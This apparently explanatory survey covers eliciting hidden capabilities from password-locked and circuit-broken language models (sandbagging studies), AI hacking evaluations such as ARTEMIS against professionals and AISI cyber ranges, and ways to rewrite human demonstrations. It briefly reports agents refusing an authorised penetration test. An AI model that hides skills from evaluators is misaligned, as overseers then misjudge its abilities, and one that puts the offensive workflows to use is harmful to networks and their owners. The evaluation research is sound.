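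A rise in score doesn't prove that a skill was hidden, because the same training also raised the scores of some models that had no lock. On tic-tac-toe, most of them reached nearly 100% because the opponent always gave the same reply to a given move, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

### Locks that fine-tuning did not open

Taylor and colleagues also tested whether a demonstration of one task would help on another. It usually did for Cedar. A worked answer to a hard science question raised its score by 17 points on capture-the-flag challenges and by 41 points on tic-tac-toe. For Oak, demonstrations of other tasks had almost no effect on its capture-the-flag score. When a model underperforms on only one kind of task, an evaluator can't count on demonstrations of other tasks to bring out the hidden capability. This matters most when the task is hard to demonstrate.

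Taylor and colleagues also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Earlier researchers, including Hofstätter and co-authors, had brought out hidden capabilities this way. But neither Cedar nor Oak improved, and their scores on most tasks fell. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the tasks being tested.

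Circuit-broken models have given mixed results. In one built by Le and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the hidden performance. With the password, the model came within 4 percentage points of the original model's accuracy, so it still had the skill.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports almost the opposite pattern on the models that Hofstätter and co-authors released. The table compares fine-tuning, averaged over five runs, with putting five worked examples in the prompt.

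| Released model | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning all weights | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base version | 57.8% | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Password-locked, assistant version | 51.4% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Circuit-broken, base version | 26.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| Circuit-broken, assistant version | 28.1% | 29.4% | 34.0% |

Fine-tuning did far worse than the prompt on both password-locked models. An evaluator who relied on fine-tuning would have reported about 18% for the password-locked assistant, which scored 51% with five examples in its prompt. A failed imitation test can lead to this kind of underestimate, though a difference between human and model methods is unlikely to be the cause here, because a multiple-choice answer doesn't record a method. The loss must come from the training itself.

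The demonstrations might have been a poor match for the released models. The researchers took them from MMLU, but the models had learned to hide their knowledge on a different set of questions, about hazardous subjects. Results also varied a lot between runs. When the same researchers fine-tuned ordinary models instructed to answer wrongly, one, Qwen3-32B, averaged 77% on a set of science questions, with a spread of 32 points between runs. An evaluator who trained such a model only once could easily get a misleading result.

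### Why these results only partly answer the worry

The good results show that if a model already has a skill in a form close to the demonstrations, an evaluator may need only a few of them, perhaps only one, to bring it out. This removes one common reason to distrust a failed imitation test, that it used too few demonstrations, at least when the evaluator has demonstrations of the task itself and trains carefully.

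These results provide much less evidence about the strategy gap. The programming experiment had almost no such gap because Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the capable model on GPT-4's solutions, then used its answers as the behaviour to lock behind a password. The locked model had therefore already learned to write programs like GPT-4's before they used GPT-4's solutions to unlock it.

The task of explaining mistakes, where GPT-4's demonstrations fell short, differed in that the researchers had trained the model on GPT-4's explanations and then improved it further with reinforcement learning. The different result would make sense if demonstrations work less well once a model's approach has moved away from the demonstrator's.

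But the comparison is confounded because the two methods trained the model on different targets. Reinforcement learning directly rewarded closeness in meaning to GPT-4's explanations, which is also what the test measured, while supervised fine-tuning rewarded matching GPT-4's exact words. The supervised model may have performed worse because it was trained on the wrong target, even if it looked for mistakes in much the same way as GPT-4.

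The experiments also support a more hopeful reading. A science answer can't have taught Cedar to solve capture-the-flag challenges, and programming solutions can't have taught a locked model competition mathematics, so the demonstrations must have switched these models from a poor behaviour to a good one they already had. If demonstrations usually work like this, a model could respond to an expert's solution by doing the task well in its own way, without following the expert's method. Its score could then be higher than *m*(*h*), its success rate when using the human approach.

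A password-locked model, however, already has a good behaviour to switch to, because the researchers put it there. Roger and Greenblatt point out that their models had trained on actual examples of good answers, which may make them easier to unlock, and say that password-locked models are "not an amazing model" of cases where someone fails to elicit a skill by accident. An ordinary model that could do a task in thirty small steps may never have done it that way. It might have no good behaviour to switch to, and training it on an expert's ten large steps would push it towards the wrong approach.

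Claude stood in for human experts in the test with Cedar and Oak, which probably improved the results too, because models have generally learned more from other models' solutions than from people's. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations from a different model could disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive style, as the 2026 study of off-model training later found for several models' mathematics. Both locked models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, so they had less of a distinctive style to disrupt.

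### What an experiment with a large gap would look like

A better test of the worry would hide a skill that a model exercises in a way people don't. Researchers could do this by extending the existing method:

1. Train a model on a task with reinforcement learning that rewards only the result, and pick a task where it ends up working differently from experts, for example by taking many more and smaller steps.
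2. Check that the difference matters by making the model follow the experts' steps and confirming that it succeeds less often.
3. Lock the skill behind a password.
4. Ask experts to record solutions without ever seeing the model's.
5. Fine-tune one copy of the locked model on the experts' solutions and another on the same number of the model's own unlocked solutions.
6. Fine-tune a copy that never learned the skill on the experts' solutions, to measure how much they teach.

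If the experts' solutions unlocked the skill as well as the model's own did, the hopeful reading would be right, and a strategy gap would matter much less for imitation tests. If they unlocked much less of it, and adding more of them didn't help, the shortfall would directly measure how much human demonstrations can understate what a model can do. Repeating the experiment with several planted approaches, some similar to the experts' and some very different, would show how large the difference has to be before the test fails.

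None of the studies described here ran this experiment. The work on explaining mistakes comes closest, because reinforcement learning had shaped the hidden skill and the researchers compared GPT-4's demonstrations with the model's own answers. Testing human demonstrations would require explanations written by programmers and a score that doesn't depend on resembling GPT-4's, such as whether someone can use the explanation to fix the program.

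## What do hacking evaluations show about human and model approaches?

Changing only how a model approached the tasks raised its score on one set of hacking tests from almost zero to full marks. When AI agents and human professionals tested the same network, the agents broke into a server that every professional had given up on, but missed a serious flaw that most of the professionals had found. Both results make Redwood's worry that imitation tests can understate a model's ability plausible for hacking, although neither involved training a model on human demonstrations.

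### How evaluators measure hacking skill

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. *InterCode* (2023) collected 100 of them from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level. It notes that the puzzles require a model to split a goal into smaller problems, plan several steps ahead and change strategy when a plan fails. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) used the same set after repairing minor faults in the testing software and leaving out some unsolvable puzzles, which would otherwise have counted as failures by the model.

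In a vulnerability benchmark, the model gets a program and has to find and trigger a flaw in it. A cyber range simulates a company's whole network, so the attacker has to link many steps across several machines.

Hacking evaluations score only the result, so a model that succeeds gets full credit even if it used a method no human would try. This makes them useful for looking for differences between human and model approaches.

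Evaluators often describe a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it timed human experts on over a third of its puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

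How long a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a model. AISI points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

### Ten professionals and several AI agents on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison, made on a working university network with about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for security flaws and asked them to spend at least ten hours on it. They gave several AI agents the same kind of computer and the same network to test. The university had agreed to the work, and its staff fixed the flaws afterwards.

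The researchers also built their own agent scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervising model keeps a task list and gives subtasks to other models, each with instructions written for its subtask. Another part checks whether a reported flaw is real. ARTEMIS works in sessions and summarises its progress at the end of each so it can continue for many hours.

Each flaw earned points for how hard it was to find and exploit, plus more for how serious it was. The table gives the two highest human scores, the lowest human score, and the score of every agent that found a flaw.

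| Participant | Flaws reported | Share that were real | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
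| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its developers also designed the scoring, which weighted technical difficulty more heavily than such tests usually do. This didn't help ARTEMIS much, because it would have come second on seriousness alone and third on difficulty alone.

A test of ten people on one network is too small for firm conclusions about whether professionals or models are better at hacking. The professionals also had much less time than the one or two weeks most such tests take, and the university's security staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The study is more useful here as a record of how the professionals and the models worked.

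### Flaws that only one side found

ARTEMIS followed much the same general plan as the professionals. Both scanned the network, picked a target, probed it, tried to exploit what they found, and started again. They differed in how they carried out those steps.

Six professionals found a flaw in a server with a modern web management page. An older server had the same flaw, but the professionals gave up on it because browsers blocked its outdated page. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into the older server because they worked from the command line and didn't need a browser.

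The opposite happened with a program for controlling Windows machines remotely. Eight professionals found a serious flaw by using its graphical interface, which ARTEMIS couldn't operate well. ARTEMIS looked up known problems with the program, reported some minor ones and moved on.

If an evaluator had trained a model on these ten professionals' logs, the model would have learned to give up on the older server. For the remote-control program, it would have been trained on a route through a graphical interface that it might not have been able to follow. Better demonstrations could probably have fixed the first problem, since a professional can use a command line too. That part of the strategy gap therefore lies within *S*, the earlier formula's set of approaches that humans can carry out.

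ARTEMIS also worked in parallel, with up to eight sub-agents at once. When a scan found something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate and kept scanning. One of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server early but never returned to it, although others reported it. A person can't demonstrate eight investigations at once, but can write a list and work through it. Parallel work may therefore have helped ARTEMIS more by saving time than by adding skill.

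Some human habits would have helped ARTEMIS. After finding a flaw, the best professionals tended to use it to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported it straight away and looked elsewhere. ARTEMIS was also more likely to report flaws that weren't real. In one case, it took a server's reply to mean that a login had worked, but a person using a browser would have seen that the server had sent them back to the login page.

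### The same model in different agent designs

GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. The ARTEMIS score beat half of the professionals, and the CyAgent score beat none of them. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for the full ten hours that counted. ARTEMIS therefore scored higher partly because it kept working and partly because of how it divided up the work.

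Two more agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused to do the task, and Incalmo got stuck at the start because it had to follow a rigid plan. ARTEMIS never refused, although it used the same underlying models as Claude Code and MAPTA. An evaluator who had tried only the first three agents would have recorded zero for models that can compete with professionals.

The agent's design made hardly any difference on capture-the-flag puzzles. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of these puzzles, and it solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap they attribute to chance. But on the university network, the same two designs scored 53.2 and 19.4. ARTEMIS adds planning and endurance, which matter less when a puzzle involves one machine and always has an answer. Evaluators therefore can't conclude from short puzzles that an agent's design matters little on long tasks.

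The researchers also tested why ARTEMIS missed four flaws that humans found. They asked the GPT-5 version to look for each one, with five levels of hint that ranged from detailed guidance to just the name of the machine. It found all four at least once, though one only with the most detailed hint. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly struggled to recognise where a flaw might be, and could usually exploit one once it knew where to look.

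However, knowing where to look is a large part of the skill, so a detailed hint may break Greenblatt and colleagues' rule that a prompt must not supply the capability itself. The agent also had only one try at each level, so chance could explain some of the pattern. Still, the trials show that an attempt can fail because of one weakness, which a score of zero doesn't identify.

### Copying a human researcher's workflow

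Human demonstrators' methods can sometimes help models. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, described Naptime, a system that raised models' scores by having them work in a way based on a human researcher's.

Glazunov and Brand used CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. Its designers had found that language models did poorly on it and concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their current state. But the benchmark showed a model a program's source code and required it to reply at once with an input that would break the program, without writing any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand thought this was unrealistically difficult, because human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it many times.

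Naptime let the model reason in writing, look up parts of the code, run small calculations and watch the program run. An automatic check tested whether an attack had worked. The model could make several separate attempts of up to 16 steps each.

The next table shows the scores on two groups of tests. In the first, the model has to exploit a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory. In the second, it has to make a more complicated program crash. A score of 1.00 means the model solved every test.

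| Tests and model | Immediate answer, 1 attempt | Immediate answer, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| First group, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| First group, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Second group, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Second group, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

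The figures for the second group come from a rerun. Glazunov and Brand had noticed that many of the programs contained an easy crash that the benchmark's designers hadn't intended, so they removed it.

Repeated guessing did little for GPT-4 Turbo on the first group, where even 20 immediate answers scored only 0.20, far below a single attempt with Naptime. On the second group, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime when it had one attempt but much better when it had 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime on the first group, probably because it couldn't reliably combine so many tools. An approach that works well for one model can therefore work poorly for another.

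The researchers also added one sentence telling the model that it had to exploit a flaw, which the original instructions never mentioned. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the first group, with 20 attempts, then rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

Naptime is good evidence that some human ways of working suit language models. Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a real, previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

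But the comparison was with an immediate answer, and most human experts would also fail if they had to answer immediately. It doesn't show that the human workflow is the best one for a model, and Glazunov and Brand write that it is "not necessarily an optimal way for an LLM to solve a task". They had hoped that a model would weigh several ideas within one attempt, as a person might, but this turned out to be very inefficient. They got better results by departing from the human workflow and running separate attempts, each free to follow its own idea.

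Naptime also copied much less from human experts than an imitation test would. It gave the model a researcher's tools and cycle of guessing and checking, but the model chose every step and wrote its own reasoning. An imitation test also trains the model on the expert's particular steps. So a model could do well with an expert's general workflow and still do badly when trained on that expert's logs.

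### More tokens for the same model

Larger token budgets have changed hacking scores about as much as new agent designs have. The budget limits how many tokens the model can read and write in each attempt, including earlier text that it rereads at each step. A person who works for 20 hours leaves a log far shorter than the tens of millions of tokens that a model may use on the same task.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's puzzles only when the institute raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10, which many attackers could afford.

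A follow-up with more models, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), plotted ten models' scores on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles against the number of tokens used. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. The models learned after each submission whether it was correct, as a real attacker usually would.

A larger token budget also lengthens the measured time horizon. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizon on its puzzles was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is less certain because, as of May 2026, the longest puzzle in the set would take an expert 12 hours. AISI kept the lower limit for its regular measurements so that it could compare old and new models, and it says this understates what the new ones can do.

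The clearest case is a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

| When reported | Model | Completed the range | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | 16 of 32 |
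| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 of 32 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | – |

The April figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither range had defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so success doesn't mean a model could attack a well-defended company.

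A larger budget doesn't by itself make a model work in a less human way. Some of the extra tokens let it continue the same plan for longer, as an expert could with more time. An evaluator can also give a large budget to a model trained on human demonstrations, but the model may not use it. If the experts' logs are short and contain few failed attempts, the model may learn to finish early and seldom retry. Its score would then stop rising at a budget where the score of a model without this training was still rising. None of these experiments tested this.

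An AISI finding suggests that the gap between human and model approaches has limits. Across 78 hacking puzzles, the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a puzzle rose roughly in line with the time a person would need. AISI takes this to mean that the task itself sets a minimum amount of work. If models usually had shortcuts that humans lacked, human time would be a much worse guide to how many tokens models need. But puzzles varied a lot around this trend, so a model could still have a much better approach than humans on particular puzzles.

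Splitting a budget between many short attempts isn't always worthwhile either. On the other benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues studied, this worked best for questions a model could answer in isolation. It helped least when the model worked in an environment that kept the effects of its earlier actions, as a computer network does. Running twenty quick attempts may therefore suit a model fixing a small bug better than one working through a network.

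### A network with no planned way in

The designers of The Last Ones built in a route to its goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its attempts that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it.

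The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

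It is hard to prepare demonstrations for tests like Zero Energy. An expert would first have had to discover a route, and a log of the successful route might leave out most of the experiments that led to it. For The Last Ones, by contrast, the designers could have shown an expert the route and recorded each step.

The models' approach still sounds familiar, since they form hypotheses and test them, as Glazunov and Brand say human researchers do. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that models can find their own way to a goal, but weaker evidence that people couldn't follow how they do it.

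The test conditions limit what the success itself shows. A configuration error gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and no human team was defending the network. Still, AISI thinks the models can probably do more and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

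Shorter tests would have shown much less of the difference between the two generations of models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual challenges. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and Sol scored 94%. On finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%, and the two were almost equal on avoiding detection. Small differences in reliability can grow over a long task, as in the earlier invented example with ten large steps and thirty small ones. Irregular also found that Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets, so success on Zero Energy doesn't extend to every well-protected system.

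### Training on records of solved challenges

People who solve capture-the-flag puzzles often publish write-ups of how they did it. As demonstrations, these may be incomplete because, like other worked solutions, they may leave out failed plans and most of the computer's output. A model that acts as an agent has to choose one command, read the output and then choose the next, so it needs examples in that form.

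*Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes a way to turn write-ups into such examples without running the puzzles. A language model simulates the computer and responds to a "player's" commands. Its instructions require it to enforce the order of events. For example, if the player tries to create a file and run it in the same turn, the simulated computer has to reply that the file doesn't exist. This teaches the step-by-step process that a write-up lacks, although a simulated computer can give replies that a real one never would.

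Real environments avoid that risk. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) presents 658 working puzzles that an automated process built from public materials. The researchers trained models on just 486 logs from these puzzles, after checking the logs by running them. The trained models scored up to 9.9 percentage points higher than strong baselines on three sets of puzzles, including InterCode's and Cybench.

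So fine-tuning on a few hundred good logs can improve a model's hacking, which supports using fine-tuning in evaluations. But the gain doesn't show how close the trained models came to their best possible performance. After a ten-point rise, a model could be near its limit or still far below it.

### Has anyone run the test in Redwood's example?

None of the studies described here tested whether training on human demonstrations understates how well a model can hack. Such a test would train a model on records of human experts hacking, then compare its success with that of the same model using its own best approach. The ARTEMIS study compared humans with agents but trained no models. AISI varied the budget and Naptime varied the tools, but neither trained models on human records. CTF-Dojo trained models on logs, but it compared them with baseline models and didn't search for each model's best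 approach.

Lin and colleagues came close to having the necessary data. They recorded ten professionals working on a network and ran agents on the same network. The remaining step would be to train a model on such recordings and test it on a different practice network against a copy not trained on them, run in a scaffold like ARTEMIS, with the same tools and token budget for both. Recordings of ten people on one network would probably be too few, and many more would be needed so that the effects of limited data aren't mistaken for a gap in strategy.

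It is hard to predict from the professionals' work how a model trained on their logs would perform. The model could learn to follow up a flaw before moving on, which ARTEMIS often failed to do. It could also learn to rely on a browser and to give up on a server that the browser won't open.

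## Can human demonstrations be rewritten so that a model can use them?

Rewriting demonstrations helps when the expert left out steps that the model needs. In one set of experiments, fine-tuning on experts' solutions to mathematics problems made a model worse at new problems, while fine-tuning on expanded versions of the same solutions made it better, at least when it had many attempts. The expanded versions still follow the expert's plan, so they do little for a model that works best with a different approach.

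Rewriting methods keep the human's knowledge of what works, which may be a full solution, a sequence of clicks or only a final answer. A model then writes the rest in steps that it can follow. This happens after the human has finished, so the expert doesn't have to be present, unlike in Christiano's game, where the human adapts to the learner while both are working. Du and colleagues tried a light version of rewriting by having a chat model edit their volunteers' solutions.

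### One terse step and two expansions

Suppose a problem says that *x* + 1/*x* = 3 and asks for *x*³ + 1/*x*³. The expert writes one line: "Cubing gives 27 − 9 = 18." Someone used to competition mathematics can work out where the 9 comes from, but a model that imitates the line has to produce the 9 without writing anything down. If an evaluator shows a model this line and asks it to spell everything out, it might write either of these invented expansions:

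| Step | Expansion A | Expansion B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*x* + 1/*x*)³ = *x*³ + 1/*x*³ + 3(*x* + 1/*x*) | Cubing 3 gives 27 |
| 2 | The left side is 3³ = 27 | We then take away 9 |
| 3 | The last term is 3 × 3 = 9 | 27 − 9 = 18 |
| 4 | So *x*³ + 1/*x*³ = 27 − 9 = 18 | – |

Both expansions pass a check of the final answer, but only A passes a check that each line follows from the ones before it, because B subtracts 9 only because the expert did. A model that learned from B might also subtract 9 when *x* + 1/*x* = 4 and answer 55, whereas the method in A gives 64 − 12 = 52.

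### Expanding complete solutions

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents a method called Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL). The paper argues that experts write for human readers, who can fill in gaps. In one geometry problem, the expert's solution assumes without proof that an angle is acute, and the model's expanded version adds the proof.

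DAIL has three steps:

1. Make a guided copy of the model by putting the expert's solution in its prompt. The instructions tell it to reason as if it were solving the problem for the first time, to derive every result and never to mention the solution.
2. Have the guided copy write an expanded solution.
3. Train the original model to produce the expanded solution from the problem alone.

Reasoning models need a change to the second step. When they could see the solution, they kept referring to it and corrected themselves less than usual. Mendes and colleagues therefore let the unguided model propose each token. The token stays if the guided copy gives it a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise, the guided copy chooses one. As in DAgger, the learner leads and the teacher steps in when needed, so the text stays closer to the model's normal way of reasoning.

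The third step has to deal with expansions like B. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to copy every token, including the unexplained 9. Mendes and colleagues add a second copy that sees only the final answer and a list of numbers from the expert's solution, here 18, 27 and 9. This results-only copy is good at jumping from one number to the next without a reason, and the training pushes the model away from it. If *q*, *g* and *r* are the next-token probabilities of the model in training, the guided copy and the results-only copy, the loss is

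$$L = \sum_t \left[ D(q_t \,\|\, g_t) - \gamma\, D(q_t \,\|\, r_t) \right], \qquad D(q\,\|\,g) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{g(v)}.$$

The divergence *D* is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The researchers set γ to 0.1. Suppose the guided copy would explain the 9 with probability 0.8 and the results-only copy would do so with probability 0.3. The loss is then lowest when the model explains the 9 with a probability of about 0.84. The second term thus makes the model explain the 9 slightly more often than the guided copy does, but it can't supply an explanation that the guided copy never gives.

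### What the expanded solutions achieved

Mendes and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on 417 old AIME problems that it had failed to solve in any of 32 attempts. The solutions came from an online community of competition mathematicians, and the expanded versions were about four times as long. The next table gives scores on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems.

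| Further training | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@128 | BeyondAIME, pass@1 | BeyondAIME, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 51.7% | 4.1% | 41.0% |
| RL on the same 417 problems | 9.0% | 53.3% | 4.2% | 40.0% |
| The same, followed by RL with hints | 11.0% | 46.7% | 3.3% | 36.0% |
| RL on over 40,000 problems | 12.0% | 41.7% | 4.9% | 27.0% |
| DAIL | 8.8% | 63.3% | 4.3% | 46.0% |

After DAIL, the model could solve seven more of the AIME problems within 128 attempts, but it was no more likely to solve a problem on any one attempt, so an evaluator who counted single attempts would have seen no benefit. Plain fine-tuning on the experts' solutions lowered performance on new problems, although it gave some of the highest scores on the 417 training problems. Because the same solutions helped the model once they were rewritten, this is direct evidence that a model can fail an imitation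 test because of how the experts wrote.

Most of the gain seems to come from the expansion rather than the results-only copy. On BeyondAIME, the model scored 44% when trained only to match its guided copy and 46% when trained with the full loss, a difference of two problems.

The researchers also trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on 669 olympiad proofs by a coach of the US team. Proofs have no final answer for a checker to score, so outcome-based reinforcement learning can't easily use them. Within 128 attempts, the trained models solved about as many problems as the originals did with twice as many tokens per attempt. But these tests used limits of only 512 to 4,096 tokens, and reasoning models can write tens of thousands. The expanded proofs also stopped after 256 tokens, so the models learned mainly how to begin. The results don't show that DAIL raises the best score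 a reasoning model can reach with a much higher token limit.

The method also needs a model that can fill in the gaps. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, gained nothing from the 417 problems. Its pass@128 on BeyondAIME stayed at 24%, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47%.

### Giving the model less of the solution

An older method gives the model only the final answer. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write its reasoning for many questions and kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer and asked it to reason towards that answer. For example, if the model is asked where you put your grapes just before checking out and told that the answer is "grocery cart", it can explain that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before someone pays. The researchers then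 removed the hints, trained the original model on all the reasoning they had kept, and repeated the process.

The model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters. It scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. It scored 12.5 percentage points higher than a copy trained to give answers directly.

*STaR* supplies no human method, so the model can use whatever method suits it, but this helps only if the model can find one once it knows the answer. When Mendes and colleagues tried reasoning backwards from the answer on their AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse. Knowing that the answer to an olympiad-style problem is 204 is very little help in deriving it, and a model that can't find a real derivation may write something like expansion B.

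A compromise is to start the model partway through a human solution and let it finish alone. In the earlier invented example, a model that followed an expert's ten large steps succeeded at each step 70% of the time, so it finished the task only 3% of the time. If it starts after the expert's seventh step, it finishes 34% of the time, which gives reinforcement learning successful attempts to learn from. If it can also divide the last three steps into nine small ones and succeed at each 98% of the time, it finishes 83% of the time, so training that rewards only the result will reinforce the small steps more often. The evaluator can then move the starting point back towards the beginning.

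A model trained this way can therefore find a better way to do the later part of a task, but the expert's opening limits what it can try until the starting point has moved back to the beginning of the task. There is little evidence for this approach as an elicitation method. The closest comparison in the DAIL experiments is RL with hints, shown in the table above, which gives the model a broad hint about the solution when all its own attempts fail. The model trained with hints solved fewer problems within 128 attempts than the one trained by RL without them. Mendes and colleagues think it came to rely on the hints because most of the training problems were hard enough to trigger them, but they note that hints have shown promise in much larger training runs.

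### Adding reasoning to action logs

An action log is incomplete in a different way, because it may contain every step but none of the reasons. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, with about 19 steps per task. They compressed thousands of mouse movements and key presses into actions such as "click here" or "type this", and paired each action with a screenshot from just before it. For clicks, they used a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on a button would reveal where to click.

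Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the missing reasoning for each step. One part of the system compared the screen before and after the action and judged whether the step was correct. Another wrote what the person might have been thinking, including what had happened so far and what to do next. The model being trained didn't train on wrong or unnecessary steps, but the reasoning written for the next step could include an explanation of the expert's mistake and how to correct it, which gave the model examples of recovering from errors.

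Training on about 27,000 logs of screens and actions alone gave a success rate of 4.4% on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks. With the full recipe and about the same number of logs, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 18.5%. The full recipe changed more than the reasoning, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the added reasoning. In a comparison that used the same logs and varied only the reasoning, short notes gave 11.5% and longer reasoning with error-checking gave 15.3%.

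The reasoning may have helped mainly by teaching the model during training. When Wang and colleagues had the trained model write only a brief description of each action before taking it, it scored 16.9%, close to the 18.5% it scored when it wrote out its thoughts. If the model had needed those thoughts to work out each action, its score should have dropped more without them.

Claude wrote this reasoning to train a different model, so it was off-model data, and its steps may not have suited that model. That model may also have learned things from Claude's reasoning that it lacked before and that were not in the human log.

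### Keeping only the reasoning that helps

*LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the learner write the missing reasoning and then tests whether it is useful. Its experts give no explanations. Most are programs that calculate near-perfect play in poker and other games with hidden information.

For each situation in a game, the method works as follows:

1. Tell the model roughly what the expert does, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and ask it to explain why. Collect eight explanations.
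2. Show each explanation to the model without the description from step 1, and see what move it now predicts.
3. Compare this with the model's predictions after reasoning by itself. Keep up to two explanations that bring it closest to the expert's move, provided they beat its own reasoning.
4. Train the model to write those explanations followed by the expert's actual move, and repeat for up to three rounds.

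If *x* is the situation, *y* the expert's move and *z* an explanation, the score in step 3 is

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose the model gives the expert's move a probability of 0.2 after its own reasoning and 0.5 after reading an explanation. Then Δ = log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92, and the explanation is a candidate for training. An explanation that lowers the probability to 0.1 scores −0.69, and the method discards it.

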